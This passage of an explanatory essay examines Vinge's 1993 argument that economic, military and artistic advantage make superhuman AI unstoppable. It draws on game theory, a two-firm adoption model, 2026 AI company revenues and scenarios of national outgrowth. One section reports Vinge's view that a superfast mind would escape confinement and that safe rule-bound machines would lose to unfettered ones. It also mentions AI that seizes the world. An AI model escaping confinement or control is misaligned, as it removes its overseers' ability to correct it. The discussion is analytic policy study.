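# Economic, military and artistic advantage as motives for an AI arms race

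## Vinge's argument that competition makes AI impossible to stop

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up because the other does. In artificial intelligence, the phrase mostly refers to the rivalry between the United States and China, and sometimes more loosely to the rivalry among the companies that build the most capable systems. Each competitor hopes that having better machines than the others will let it earn more, fight better or make things that others cannot. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, concluded from this motive that nobody could stop the development of machines more intelligent than people.

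In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that "the competitive advantage -- economic, military, even artistic -- of every advance in automation" is so strong that forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He wrote the paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored in March 1993. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter.

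In the NASA paper, Vinge writes of "passing laws, or having customs", while a later reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, has only "forbidding such things". The longer wording is broader because it covers professional scruples and public distaste as well as statutes. The NASA paper also makes the point that such laws work in novels, through an allusion, missing from the reprint, to Frank Herbert's *Dune*, where the law forbids anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind.

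The sentence comes from the part of the paper that asks whether the Singularity can be avoided. Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the moment when someone creates an intelligence greater than the human one and events pass beyond what people can foresee. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. People now usually call such a machine a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes it as "intelligence of far greater than human levels". The chess program on a phone can beat any grandmaster but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would outperform people by a similar margin in other fields too, including contract law and salesmanship.

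Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come. Machines might be unable to think, hardware progress might stall, or programmers might never master software of the necessary complexity, the possibility to which he gave most weight in a comment he added later. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". A technical dead end would therefore not refute him, but he would be wrong if people were able to bring about the Singularity and held back.

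### The argument in steps

Taken apart, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each advance in automation gives its holder an advantage over rivals.
2. The advantage is large enough to outweigh fear of the result.
3. A ban binds only those who obey it.
4. Someone else can go ahead, and will.
5. So restraint changes who gets there first, and does not change whether anyone does.

Vinge argues that those who abstain fall behind those who do not, and that after a while the abstainers' choices stop mattering. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course which people's decisions barely change. Because the claim is about everyone collectively, one company or country holding back does not count against it; Vinge expects some to hold back and others to step in. He offers no case histories as evidence, and he never explains what he means by "artistic".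 The closest he comes is a remark about comic-book writers who worry how to create spectacular effects once technology can produce anything visible, and some praise for the computer artist Karl Sims.

### What the holder of an advance gains

Vinge's word "competitive" points to relative gains, which exist only while others are behind. Someone who stands up at a concert, for example, sees better until the rest of the audience stands up too. An absolute gain doesn't depend on what others have, such as the hours a household saves by buying a washing machine. One machine can bring both kinds of gain, but the distinction affects what a country loses under a ban. A country that forgoes an absolute gain is poorer than it might have been, but it loses nothing by forgoing a relative gain unless somebody else takes it.

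Evidence against the first premise would be a series of advances that rivals copied before the first holder had gained much from them. Vinge gives some reason to expect this when he writes that ideas which once took decades to spread now seem to take about eighteen months, and that in the modern world losers "take on the winners' tricks" and join the winners' enterprises. This is hard to reconcile with an advantage so compelling that nobody can pass it up. Fast copying makes it more likely that someone else can go ahead, but it also makes going first less valuable. Both premises can hold at full strength only if a short lead is decisive, which is why so much of the later argument is about how fast the final stage of development would go.

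### Why frightened rivals might go on

The standard explanation for why governments would keep moving toward something they all dread is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. Suppose two shops on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. Each owner scores 3 if both close, 4 for opening alone, 1 for closing alone, and 2 if both open. If the rival closes, opening brings 4 instead of 3. If the rival opens, opening brings 2 instead of 1. So both open, and each gets 2 when they could have had 3. Fearing this result doesn't change either owner's choice, because neither can decide the joint result alone.

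An arms race can start without greed. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Suppose a family buys a large dog after a burglary. The neighbors, who have a small child, see the dog as a threat and get one too, which convinces the first family that it needed its dog. If each side keeps responding to the other, the result is an arms race. The same thing happens when parents hire tutors to compete for a fixed number of school places. Each family adds hours because the others do, and the school admits as many children as before. A 2023 essay in Time describes the classic military arms race in the same way, with both sides spending and neither gaining on the other.

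In Vinge's 1993 argument, a single rival willing to proceed at any speed is enough to defeat a ban, so no arms race is needed. He discusses such a race in later comments. In the 2013 reprint, he distinguishes a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control lasts decades or more, from a hard takeoff, which lasts a few hundred hours. He thinks the most nightmarish hard takeoff might come from two states racing with separate "manhattan projects", with the equivalent of decades of espionage compressed into the last hours and all human judgment given up. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, lists both a military arms race and a "(perhaps inadvertent) marketing coup" as ways into a hard takeoff. Against the hope that humanity will choose to slow or restrict advanced AI, Shulman (2011) points out that a lead in AI may bring overwhelming military advantage, which gives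 states a reason to pursue very dangerous research.

This argument assumes that the party who goes ahead alone comes out better, as the shopkeeper does. For superintelligence, that is far from obvious. Vinge himself insists that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, so it is unclear what the winner would gain. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the AI situation is not clearly an arms race at all, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. She grants that the people involved are certainly racing, but that does not settle whether racing serves them.

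Vinge expects the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who cause it, so he could reply that every advance up to that point might benefit its holder, and that nobody would know which one was the last. The second premise could then be true of each advance but false of the series as a whole. This is plausible, and it is probably the best reading of his phrase "every advance in automation". But it weakens his claim about deadly fear, because governments that cross a threshold without seeing it, unlike those that see it and continue, might behave differently if someone showed them where it was.

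### Cases of restraint

The second premise can also be tested against history. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. A company that drops a product because it fears lawsuits would not qualify, since it is protecting itself.

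One entry is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates its value at 1 to 10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century, which large countries and global organisations have so far not pursued. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint, and he warns that many still need much more analysis.

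These cases show that people do not always act on a large incentive, which contradicts Vinge's wording. But they are a weak test of his argument, because abstaining does not put anyone behind a rival. If one country cools the planet, its rivals get the cooler planet too, and a vaccine delayed because nobody ran a challenge trial is a loss for everyone. Better tests would be technologies that promised one state or company a lead over another, and that all of the capable parties left alone for a long time.

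### Bans, and the someone else

A ban binds only those who obey it, unless they can impose it on everyone else, for instance by controlling an input that everyone needs. A case in which someone wanted to violate the ban but could not would therefore count against the third premise.

The fourth premise requires both ability and will. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes the ability. It argues that innovation needs an educated population, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, so most of it happens in a few places, and countries that flout international rules or norms do not usually attract it. Copying is much easier, since the designs and skills already exist and the benefits are obvious. On this view, it is far easier to prevent an invention through regulation than to stop an existing one from spreading. Vinge's sentence does not distinguish invention from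 copying. His "someone else" is much less convincing for a machine that nobody has yet built than for one that a dozen laboratories could copy next year.

The argument has changed most since 1993 in what it says about will. Vinge's "someone else" was any other party, but in the version the essay in Time describes, it is someone less responsible, either a more reckless laboratory or a foreign one. Going ahead therefore becomes a duty as well as a temptation, and restraint by careful developers looks harmful. Evidence that the supposed rival was not trying, or would have stopped too, would count against this argument.

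Even if every premise of Vinge's argument holds, its conclusion ignores the value of delay. If a ban hands the lead to someone who builds the AI eight years later than the first party would have, those years may be very valuable to people trying to learn how to control it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that seizes the world: build a less destructive one even earlier, or try to avert such machines, at least while nobody can tell how dangerous they are. Vinge's argument supports the first response only if the second gains nothing, not even delay. The historical record is mixed on whether bans merely move a technology elsewhere.

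### Why competition would favour the dangerous version

Vinge returns to competition later, when he discusses ways to control superhuman machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people confine such machines and examine their results before using them. Vinge thought that physical confinement would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers could do ten years of planning in about five minutes of their time. The other method is to build rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", so commercial and political competition would favour the more dangerous models.

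Vinge's argument applies even if nobody breaks a ban. If one purchasing program asks a person before each payment and a rival pays without asking, the rival sells better as long as it is faster and nothing has gone wrong yet. The maker of the first program then has to drop the questions or lose the customer. The argument assumes that safety reduces ability and that buyers choose on ability. Either assumption could be false; car buyers, for example, want brakes even though they add weight. The argument would be weaker if a method of control reduced performance only slightly, if buyers paid extra for a machine that reliably did what they asked, or if a rule applied to every seller at once. Vinge introduces the claim with "I think" and, writing in 1993 when there was nothing to measure, gives no measurements.

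Vinge still thought people's choices mattered. Humans are "the initiators", he wrote, and can still set the initial conditions. He preferred work on intelligence amplification, which means making people more capable through computers and networks, though he admitted that some of those projects also looked a little scary. By 2005 he had softened his claim about bans, saying that there are "very good arguments" for their futility. He also recommended much more encouragement for public research on amplification, since no one could ban secret military research on it.

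### The competitors in late 2026

The "someone else" in Vinge's argument now refers to specific companies and states. The companies are frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models of their time. A bank that only uses OpenAI's model for customer chat is not a frontier developer. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi. The two states that matter most are the United States and China.

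The "someone else" in Vinge's argument depends on who is holding back. If OpenAI holds back, the someone else is first of all Anthropic or Google, and a single American law could bind all three companies. For the US government, it is China, where American law does not apply.

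## Economic advantage for companies

Vinge's sentence covers both companies that use AI and companies that develop it, but the two need separate treatment because they lose their advantage in different ways. A law firm that pays for Claude wants lower costs than other law firms, and it loses that advantage when its competitors buy the same product. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants a better model than OpenAI's so that law firms pay Anthropic, and it loses its advantage when another developer builds a better model.

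### Firms that use AI

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell. A unit costs 40 to make. Each firm picks the most profitable output given what the other sells, so each sells 20 units. The price is then 60, so each firm makes 20 per unit, for a profit of 400.

Now an AI system comes on sale that cuts the cost of a unit to 31, for a fixed price of 200 a year. If one firm buys it, that firm expands to 26 units, the other shrinks to 17, and the price falls to 57. The adopter makes 26 on each unit, or 676 in total, and keeps 476 after paying for the system. Its rival makes 17 on each unit, or 289 in total. If both firms buy the system, each sells 23 units at a price of 54 and makes 529, or 329 after paying for the system.

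| Who adopts | Price | Adopter's profit | Non-adopter's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 60 | – | 400 | 800 |
| One firm | 57 | 476 | 289 | 924.5 |
| Both firms | 54 | 329 | – | 1,058 |

Each firm earns more by adopting the system whatever its rival does. It earns 476 instead of 400 if the rival doesn't adopt, and 329 instead of 289 if the rival does. So both adopt, and each earns 71 less than before the system existed. The firms together lose 142, while consumer surplus, the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they did pay, rises by 258. If the two owners agreed not to adopt the system, they would be protecting their profits at their customers' expense.

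The saving of 9 on each unit is an absolute gain, but competition forces the firm to pass 6 of it on to customers through a lower price, and the remaining 3 does not cover the outlay. The lone adopter's extra profit is a relative gain. A firm that adopts the system one year before its rival earns 805 over two years, barely more than the 800 it would have earned if nobody had adopted. If the rival catches up after six months, the first adopter earns less over the two years than it would have without the technology. It would still keep the system, because dropping it would cut its profit from 329 to 289.

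The outcome depends on what the system costs. If it costs less than 129, both firms adopt it and end up richer. Between 129 and 240, both adopt it and end up poorer. Between 240 and 276, one firm adopts it and the other does better to stay out. At 250, a firm that follows its rival earns 279, while one that stays out earns 289. Even in a simple model that leaves out law and scruples, Vinge's claim that nobody can afford to abstain is true only if the advance is cheap enough.

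Real firms resemble the example only if AI lowers their costs, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20 percent slower, in data from February to June 2025. It started a larger experiment with newer tools that August. METR (2026) then judged the new data unreliable because more and more developers declined to take part if they had to work without AI. Losing those developers probably makes the measured speedup too small. Their refusal suggests that the tools had improved, though developers can also like tools that slow them down.

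*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of 802 developers at a company whose management had ordered a doubling of productivity through AI. Productivity was measured in pull requests, the batches of code that a developer submits for colleagues to check. The researchers compared developers who had taken up AI with those who had not, assuming that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They also tested whether developers had merely split their work into smaller batches, worked longer hours or used the extra pull requests to fix the AI's mistakes. They concluded that the doubling was eventually within reach, but that it came more from accumulated use and changes in how people reviewed code than from the order. By then, output was limited by reviewers' attention. The study covers only one company, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more sales.

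*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how AI affected both the code developers wrote and the software that reached users. It combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use, and compared adopters with similar developers before and after adoption. Commits, the individual changes that a developer saves, rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once interactive agents were added, and 180 percent once autonomous agents were also added. Releases, the versions that go out to users, rose by only about 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total usage did not grow.

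Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values either could replace the other. As an illustration, if AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight in the standard formula, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If both start at 1, tripling AI effort raises output by 24 percent, and unlimited AI effort raises it by 26 percent. Any other weights would also put a ceiling on output as long as human effort stays the same.

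Because usage has stayed flat, more apps are competing for the same amount of users' time. A developer who ships more can therefore gain mainly relative to other developers, by drawing away their users. Users may still be better off if the apps they switch to are better, which a count of usage does not measure.

The main evidence for whole companies is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), an online survey. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, it ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 nations. Of the respondents, 36 percent worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Among firms of that size, 40 percent were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but the share who reported any contribution from AI to their organisation's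 earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent.

Three explanations fit these numbers. A human bottleneck may be limiting the savings, as in the software data. The savings may be real but go to customers, as in the two-firm example. Or it may be too early, since only 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, where agents are most common, and 3 percent in manufacturing. Price data would help distinguish these explanations, because if competition were passing on the savings, customers would be paying less where AI had spread furthest. Survey answers about earnings can't settle the question, because a manager at the firm that earns 329 could truthfully report that AI adds to profit. Without AI the firm would earn 289, even though it used to earn 400. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI, and its respondents were judging their own projects.

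So a company can face strong pressure to adopt AI even when the profit from adopting it is small, and the bill can be large. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) relays a consultant's story of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is secondhand and concerns one customer, but what customers spend is revenue for the developers, who can see their gains much more clearly than their customers can.

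### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI opened the market for generative AI with ChatGPT in 2022, but four years later Anthropic sells more. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47 percent more than in the second, and $33.24 billion over nine months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Those figures imply about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, so quarterly revenue more than tripled in half a year. The reported figures come from the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator before its shares began trading in November. A company is legally liable for the contents of such a filing, though auditors normally review quarterly figures rather than fully audit them.

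OpenAI is private and publishes no full accounts, so its figures are less reliable. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story, attributes its figure of $10 billion for the same quarter to one unnamed person. The annualized figures are even less reliable. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reports that unnamed sources told Axios at the end of September that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, also from anonymous sources, that annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before.

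These two claims cannot both describe the same quantity at the end of September, and a quarter with $10 billion in revenue comes to only $40 billion a year. An annualized run rate extends the revenue of a quarter, a month or a single day to twelve months, so a fast-growing company can get a much higher number by choosing a shorter and later period. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. OpenAI and Anthropic have also historically counted revenue differently, so the gap between them is less certain than it appears from the figures.

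Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI made an operating profit in the third quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million after making $974 million in the second. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information that cites a single unnamed source.

Revenue growth shows that customers want the product. It is harder to tell whether they reward the company that is ahead, but the timing suggests that they do. In April 2026, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Its growth then slowed from more than 140 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi attributes the slowdown to a period of weaker relative model quality, when people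 disliked several Claude releases and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand dips in the third quarter anyway. In the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was poorly received, the company's revenue reportedly stopped growing about 20 percent below internal expectations, and Google's new Neon model gained market share.

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to prospectus figures reported in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This suggests that a developer that stopped releasing models would soon lose most of its revenue. The figure overstates the loss, since some customers would presumably have stayed with the older Claude if no new one had come out, but it still shows that revenue moves quickly to newer models.

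### What could make a lead last

Scale is the simplest possible source of economic advantage. Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale, so a developer with twice as many customers has half the upfront cost per customer and can spend more on the next model. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Very few companies could match that, but Google and OpenAI can also buy computing on an enormous scale. The cost therefore protects a handful of developers from newcomers far more than it protects them from each other.

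Customer data could give a company an advantage more specific to it. If more users mean more examples of what people want and where the model fails, and the developer can train on them, the next model improves and attracts still more users. Anthropic overtook OpenAI among businesses even though OpenAI should have benefited most from this effect. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Perhaps conversations about recipes and homework don't help much with a coding agent, in which case Anthropic's records of programming work may prove more valuable. But business customers are often unwilling to let a supplier keep their data, and thezvi counts data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model.

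The most serious argument that a lead could last is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose one developer is four months ahead, and its better AI lets it do in ten months the research that takes a rival twelve. After a year, it has done work that would take the rival 14.4 months, and its lead has grown to 6.4 months. If the larger lead then speeds up its research further, the rival never catches up. Being first would then be worth far more than the revenue from any one model, because the leader would stay ahead in later models too.

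*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own work, gives some evidence that the speedup has begun. The company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. According to thezvi, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is "closing the loop", the point at which Claude continuously improves itself, and Anthropic claims there that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that point.

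Anthropic's eightfold increase in code does not mean eight times as much progress. The figure is the company's own measurement, and the software studies give a reason to discount it, since a near tripling of commits led to 30 percent more releases. AI research has its own bottlenecks, such as the computing needed to run experiments and the people who decide which ones to run. If AI takes over those decisions too, the ceiling that Demirer and colleagues estimated would no longer apply, because human effort would no longer be the bottleneck. The argument also holds only if rivals lack the same help. OpenAI's engineers have their own capable coding agents, and a leader that sells its best model is also selling it to people who build competing ones. It could keep the model for internal use, but it would lose the revenue from selling it.

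### How quickly rivals catch up

Developers have not been staying on top for longer and longer, as would be expected if AI-assisted research already gave leaders a growing lead. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports, from Epoch's count, that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

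The seven-week median understates how long a company can stay ahead, because it counts each model separately and a company's new model can replace its own previous one at the top. The lead may also change over differences too small for customers to notice. And a median for the whole period since 2024 would hide any recent trend toward longer leads. Still, developers seem to be releasing models in turn, each model leading for a while because it is the newest, and the count shows no sign of one company pulling away.

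TechCentral.ie reports an Epoch estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download for free and modify, trail closed models by about four months on average. Following is easier than leading because a follower can catch up cheaply by training on the leader's outputs, copying its methods and buying the same inputs later at lower prices. These methods bring a follower close to the leader but aren't enough on their own to put it ahead.

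Prices have fallen at a similar pace. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimates that the cost of having AI process a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell by 97 percent, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in the autumn of 2026. At that rate, prices halve about every four months, so the market price of today's best performance will have roughly halved by the time an open model matches it. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80 percent in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 percent in September. As in the two-firm example, much of the gain from better technology is going to customers.

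Programmers, at least, can easily switch between AI models. Vercel, a platform for developers, passes requests to whichever model the customer chooses. Open models handled 13 percent of the text on it in April 2026 and more than half in August. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential" for the AI companies. Yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the money spent on Vercel. Customers sent routine work to cheap models but kept paying a large premium for the best one, even though they could easily switch. This is the strongest evidence that being ahead is worth something. A bank that has spent a year fitting one model into its systems would presumably switch more slowly.

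Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90 percent price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage keeps growing as it has. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset a cut that large, and his argument doesn't address which developers would receive the money or how much it would cost to serve the extra usage. The evidence suggests that a lead is lucrative for a few months before a developer has to win it again. A temporary lead is worth less than a permanent monopoly, but it keeps developers under pressure to compete.

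### What the spending implies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Most of the growth is for data centers and the chips inside them. If the equipment lasts five years and the companies want a return of 10 percent a year, the 2026 spending alone must bring in about $190 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $108 billion a year, before running costs. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also use data centers for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, and buildings outlast chips. But the plans make sense only if the companies expect the market to become several times larger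 within a few years.

Investors in Anthropic seem to expect something similar. The company raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that people may still claim. At 25 times earnings, a generous multiple for a mature company, Anthropic would need a profit of $60 billion a year to justify that price, nearly as much as its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The research firm New Constructs called the offering "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility", but by early December the shares were trading 45 percent above the offer price.

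These sums may not reflect how much companies expect to gain. In the two-firm example, each firm pays 200 for a system and ends up 71 poorer than before. Its spending shows only that, when its rival has the system, having it too is worth over 200 more than lacking it. In the example, the difference is 240. A company that spends $150 billion on data centers may expect to win a fortune, or only to avoid losing one by falling behind. Google has reason to fear such a loss, since people who ask a chatbot may stop using its search engine. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument when it claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it closes the loop. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, described the offering as a request that investors "fund a race to more autonomous AI".

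The spending also doesn't show confidence that any one developer will stay ahead. Google builds models that compete with Claude, but it also supplies Anthropic with computing power, resells its models and owns a stake in it that was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Amazon is in much the same position. Both companies are spending huge sums in the belief that AI will be very valuable to some company, and have arranged their holdings so that they gain even if that company is Anthropic.

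## Economic advantage for countries

A country can gain from AI even when its companies do not. In the example of the two firms, the customers gained 258 and the firms lost 142, so a country containing all of them is 116 richer, even if the system is bought from abroad. If a domestic company sells the system, the 400 the firms pay for it also stays in the country, minus whatever the seller spends on foreign inputs.

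OpenAI and Anthropic have a combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, which is still only about a third of 1 percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. If leading in AI is to make a country much richer than its rivals, most of the gain will have to come from other people and businesses in the country using AI. Much of that gain is absolute, so the country keeps it after rivals catch up. But a country that gets the technology a few months early might also gain an advantage that its rivals can never make up.

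### A six-month lead under two kinds of growth

Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If output grows by 3 percent a year, the leader's output is always 1.03^0.5, or about 1.015, times the follower's. If AI makes output double every year, the ratio is 2^0.5, or about 1.41. Faster growth means the same delay leaves the follower proportionally further behind, but in both cases the ratio stays constant over time.

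The result is different if growth speeds itself up. AI systems and robots produce output that pays for more AI systems and robots, which produce still more output. A simple formula is output = 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which output would become infinite. The growth rate is also 1/(*T* − *t*), so an economy ten years from *T* grows at a rate of 10 percent a year, and an economy one year from *T* at 100 percent. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The follower is half a year behind, so its output is 1/(*T* − *t* + 0.5), and the leader is 1 + 0.5/(*T* − *t*) times as rich.

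| Leader's distance from *T* | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 years | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 years | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.01 years | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula has to fail before *T*. Suppose output cannot rise above 10. The leader reaches that limit 0.1 years before *T*, when it is six times as rich as the follower, and then stops growing. Six months later the follower reaches 10 too. So even explosive growth gives the leader only a temporary advantage, unless it uses those six months to stop the follower from catching up.

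### What would hold growth back

Growth can keep accelerating only if everything that production needs speeds up together. In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth. It considered objections, including that growth of 30 percent a year has no precedent and that a few tasks machines can't do might hold back everything else, and concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain.

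The objection about unautomated tasks extends the human bottleneck in the software studies to a whole economy. If machines take over nine-tenths of the work, the same workforce can produce ten times as much. After that one-time gain, output grows only as fast as people can increase their output on the remaining tenth.

Energy is one such limit, since data centers and robot factories need power stations, which take years to build. Chips are another, because the most advanced ones require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A country can't double its chip output in a month if ASML needs longer than that to build the machines.

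The need for physical work may be the most general limit, because power stations and chip factories have to be built. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that physical capital, such as machines and buildings, would double about once a year just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The post defines AGI as AI that can automate both mental and physical labour. At that pace, physical capital would grow by a factor of 1.41 over a six-month lead. The group later added that much faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first greatly improved its own software.

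Regulation could also slow growth, even where the technology is ready. If a drug trial has to follow patients for two years, using AI to design the drug faster doesn't shorten the trial. Voters can also reject data centers. In an essay for Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, writes that candidates who drew on anger against data centers won Senate or governor's races in states including Texas and Ohio in the 2026 midterm elections. AI might help engineers find ways around a shortage of robots, but it is less clear how it would overcome a town's opposition to a data center.

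### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought asks whether a leading country could get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, by growing, without attacking anyone. In its formula, output grows like 1/(*T* − *t*), rising without limit as time *t* approaches *T*. The lead comes from size, because a bigger economy has more output to reinvest, so it grows faster and reaches its own *T* sooner. If two economies that don't trade produce 30 and 20, and the larger would reach *T* in 30 years, the smaller would need 45. The larger is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at the start, 2.5 times after 20 years and 16 times after 29.

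Trade changes this, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it went alone, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share cannot rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from one-third to eight-thirds, it would be 73 percent of the total.) But Britain had decades before other countries industrialised on a large scale, while Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, which weakens the comparison.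 The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they would not need such a rise if they acted together.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Forethought argues that the leading country might accept this loss. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, the leading country would keep its share of world output, and an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. The leading country could also cut off trade gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

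Forethought is least sure about copying, which could help countries catch up just as it helps AI developers. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. To stop other countries from catching up this way, the American government would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad when those sales would be more profitable than ever. Forethought also expects much of the new manufacturing to happen outside the United States anyway, because most of the factories and workers are there. For example, if an American AI told a German factory how to build better robots, Germany would still have the robots.

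Secrets might become easier to keep if AIs did all the research, since rivals could no longer bribe or hire away the researchers. But this would protect only the methods, and rivals could still learn a great deal from the products. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. It considers this most plausible if the United States and its allies acted as a bloc and extended today's controls on chip exports.

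Such a bloc would also have to stay united. If 51 of 100 equal economies can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and everyone can foresee this. Forethought replies that a shared ideology might prevent a split among allies, and that a single country's government could prevent one within its borders.

A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, and a country that claimed the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead after its rivals caught up in technology. But it isn't clear that a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of this energy, particularly if other countries saw the attempt coming. A country with only a six-month lead would have to build an industry in space faster than anyone has built one on Earth.

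### Acemoglu's much smaller number

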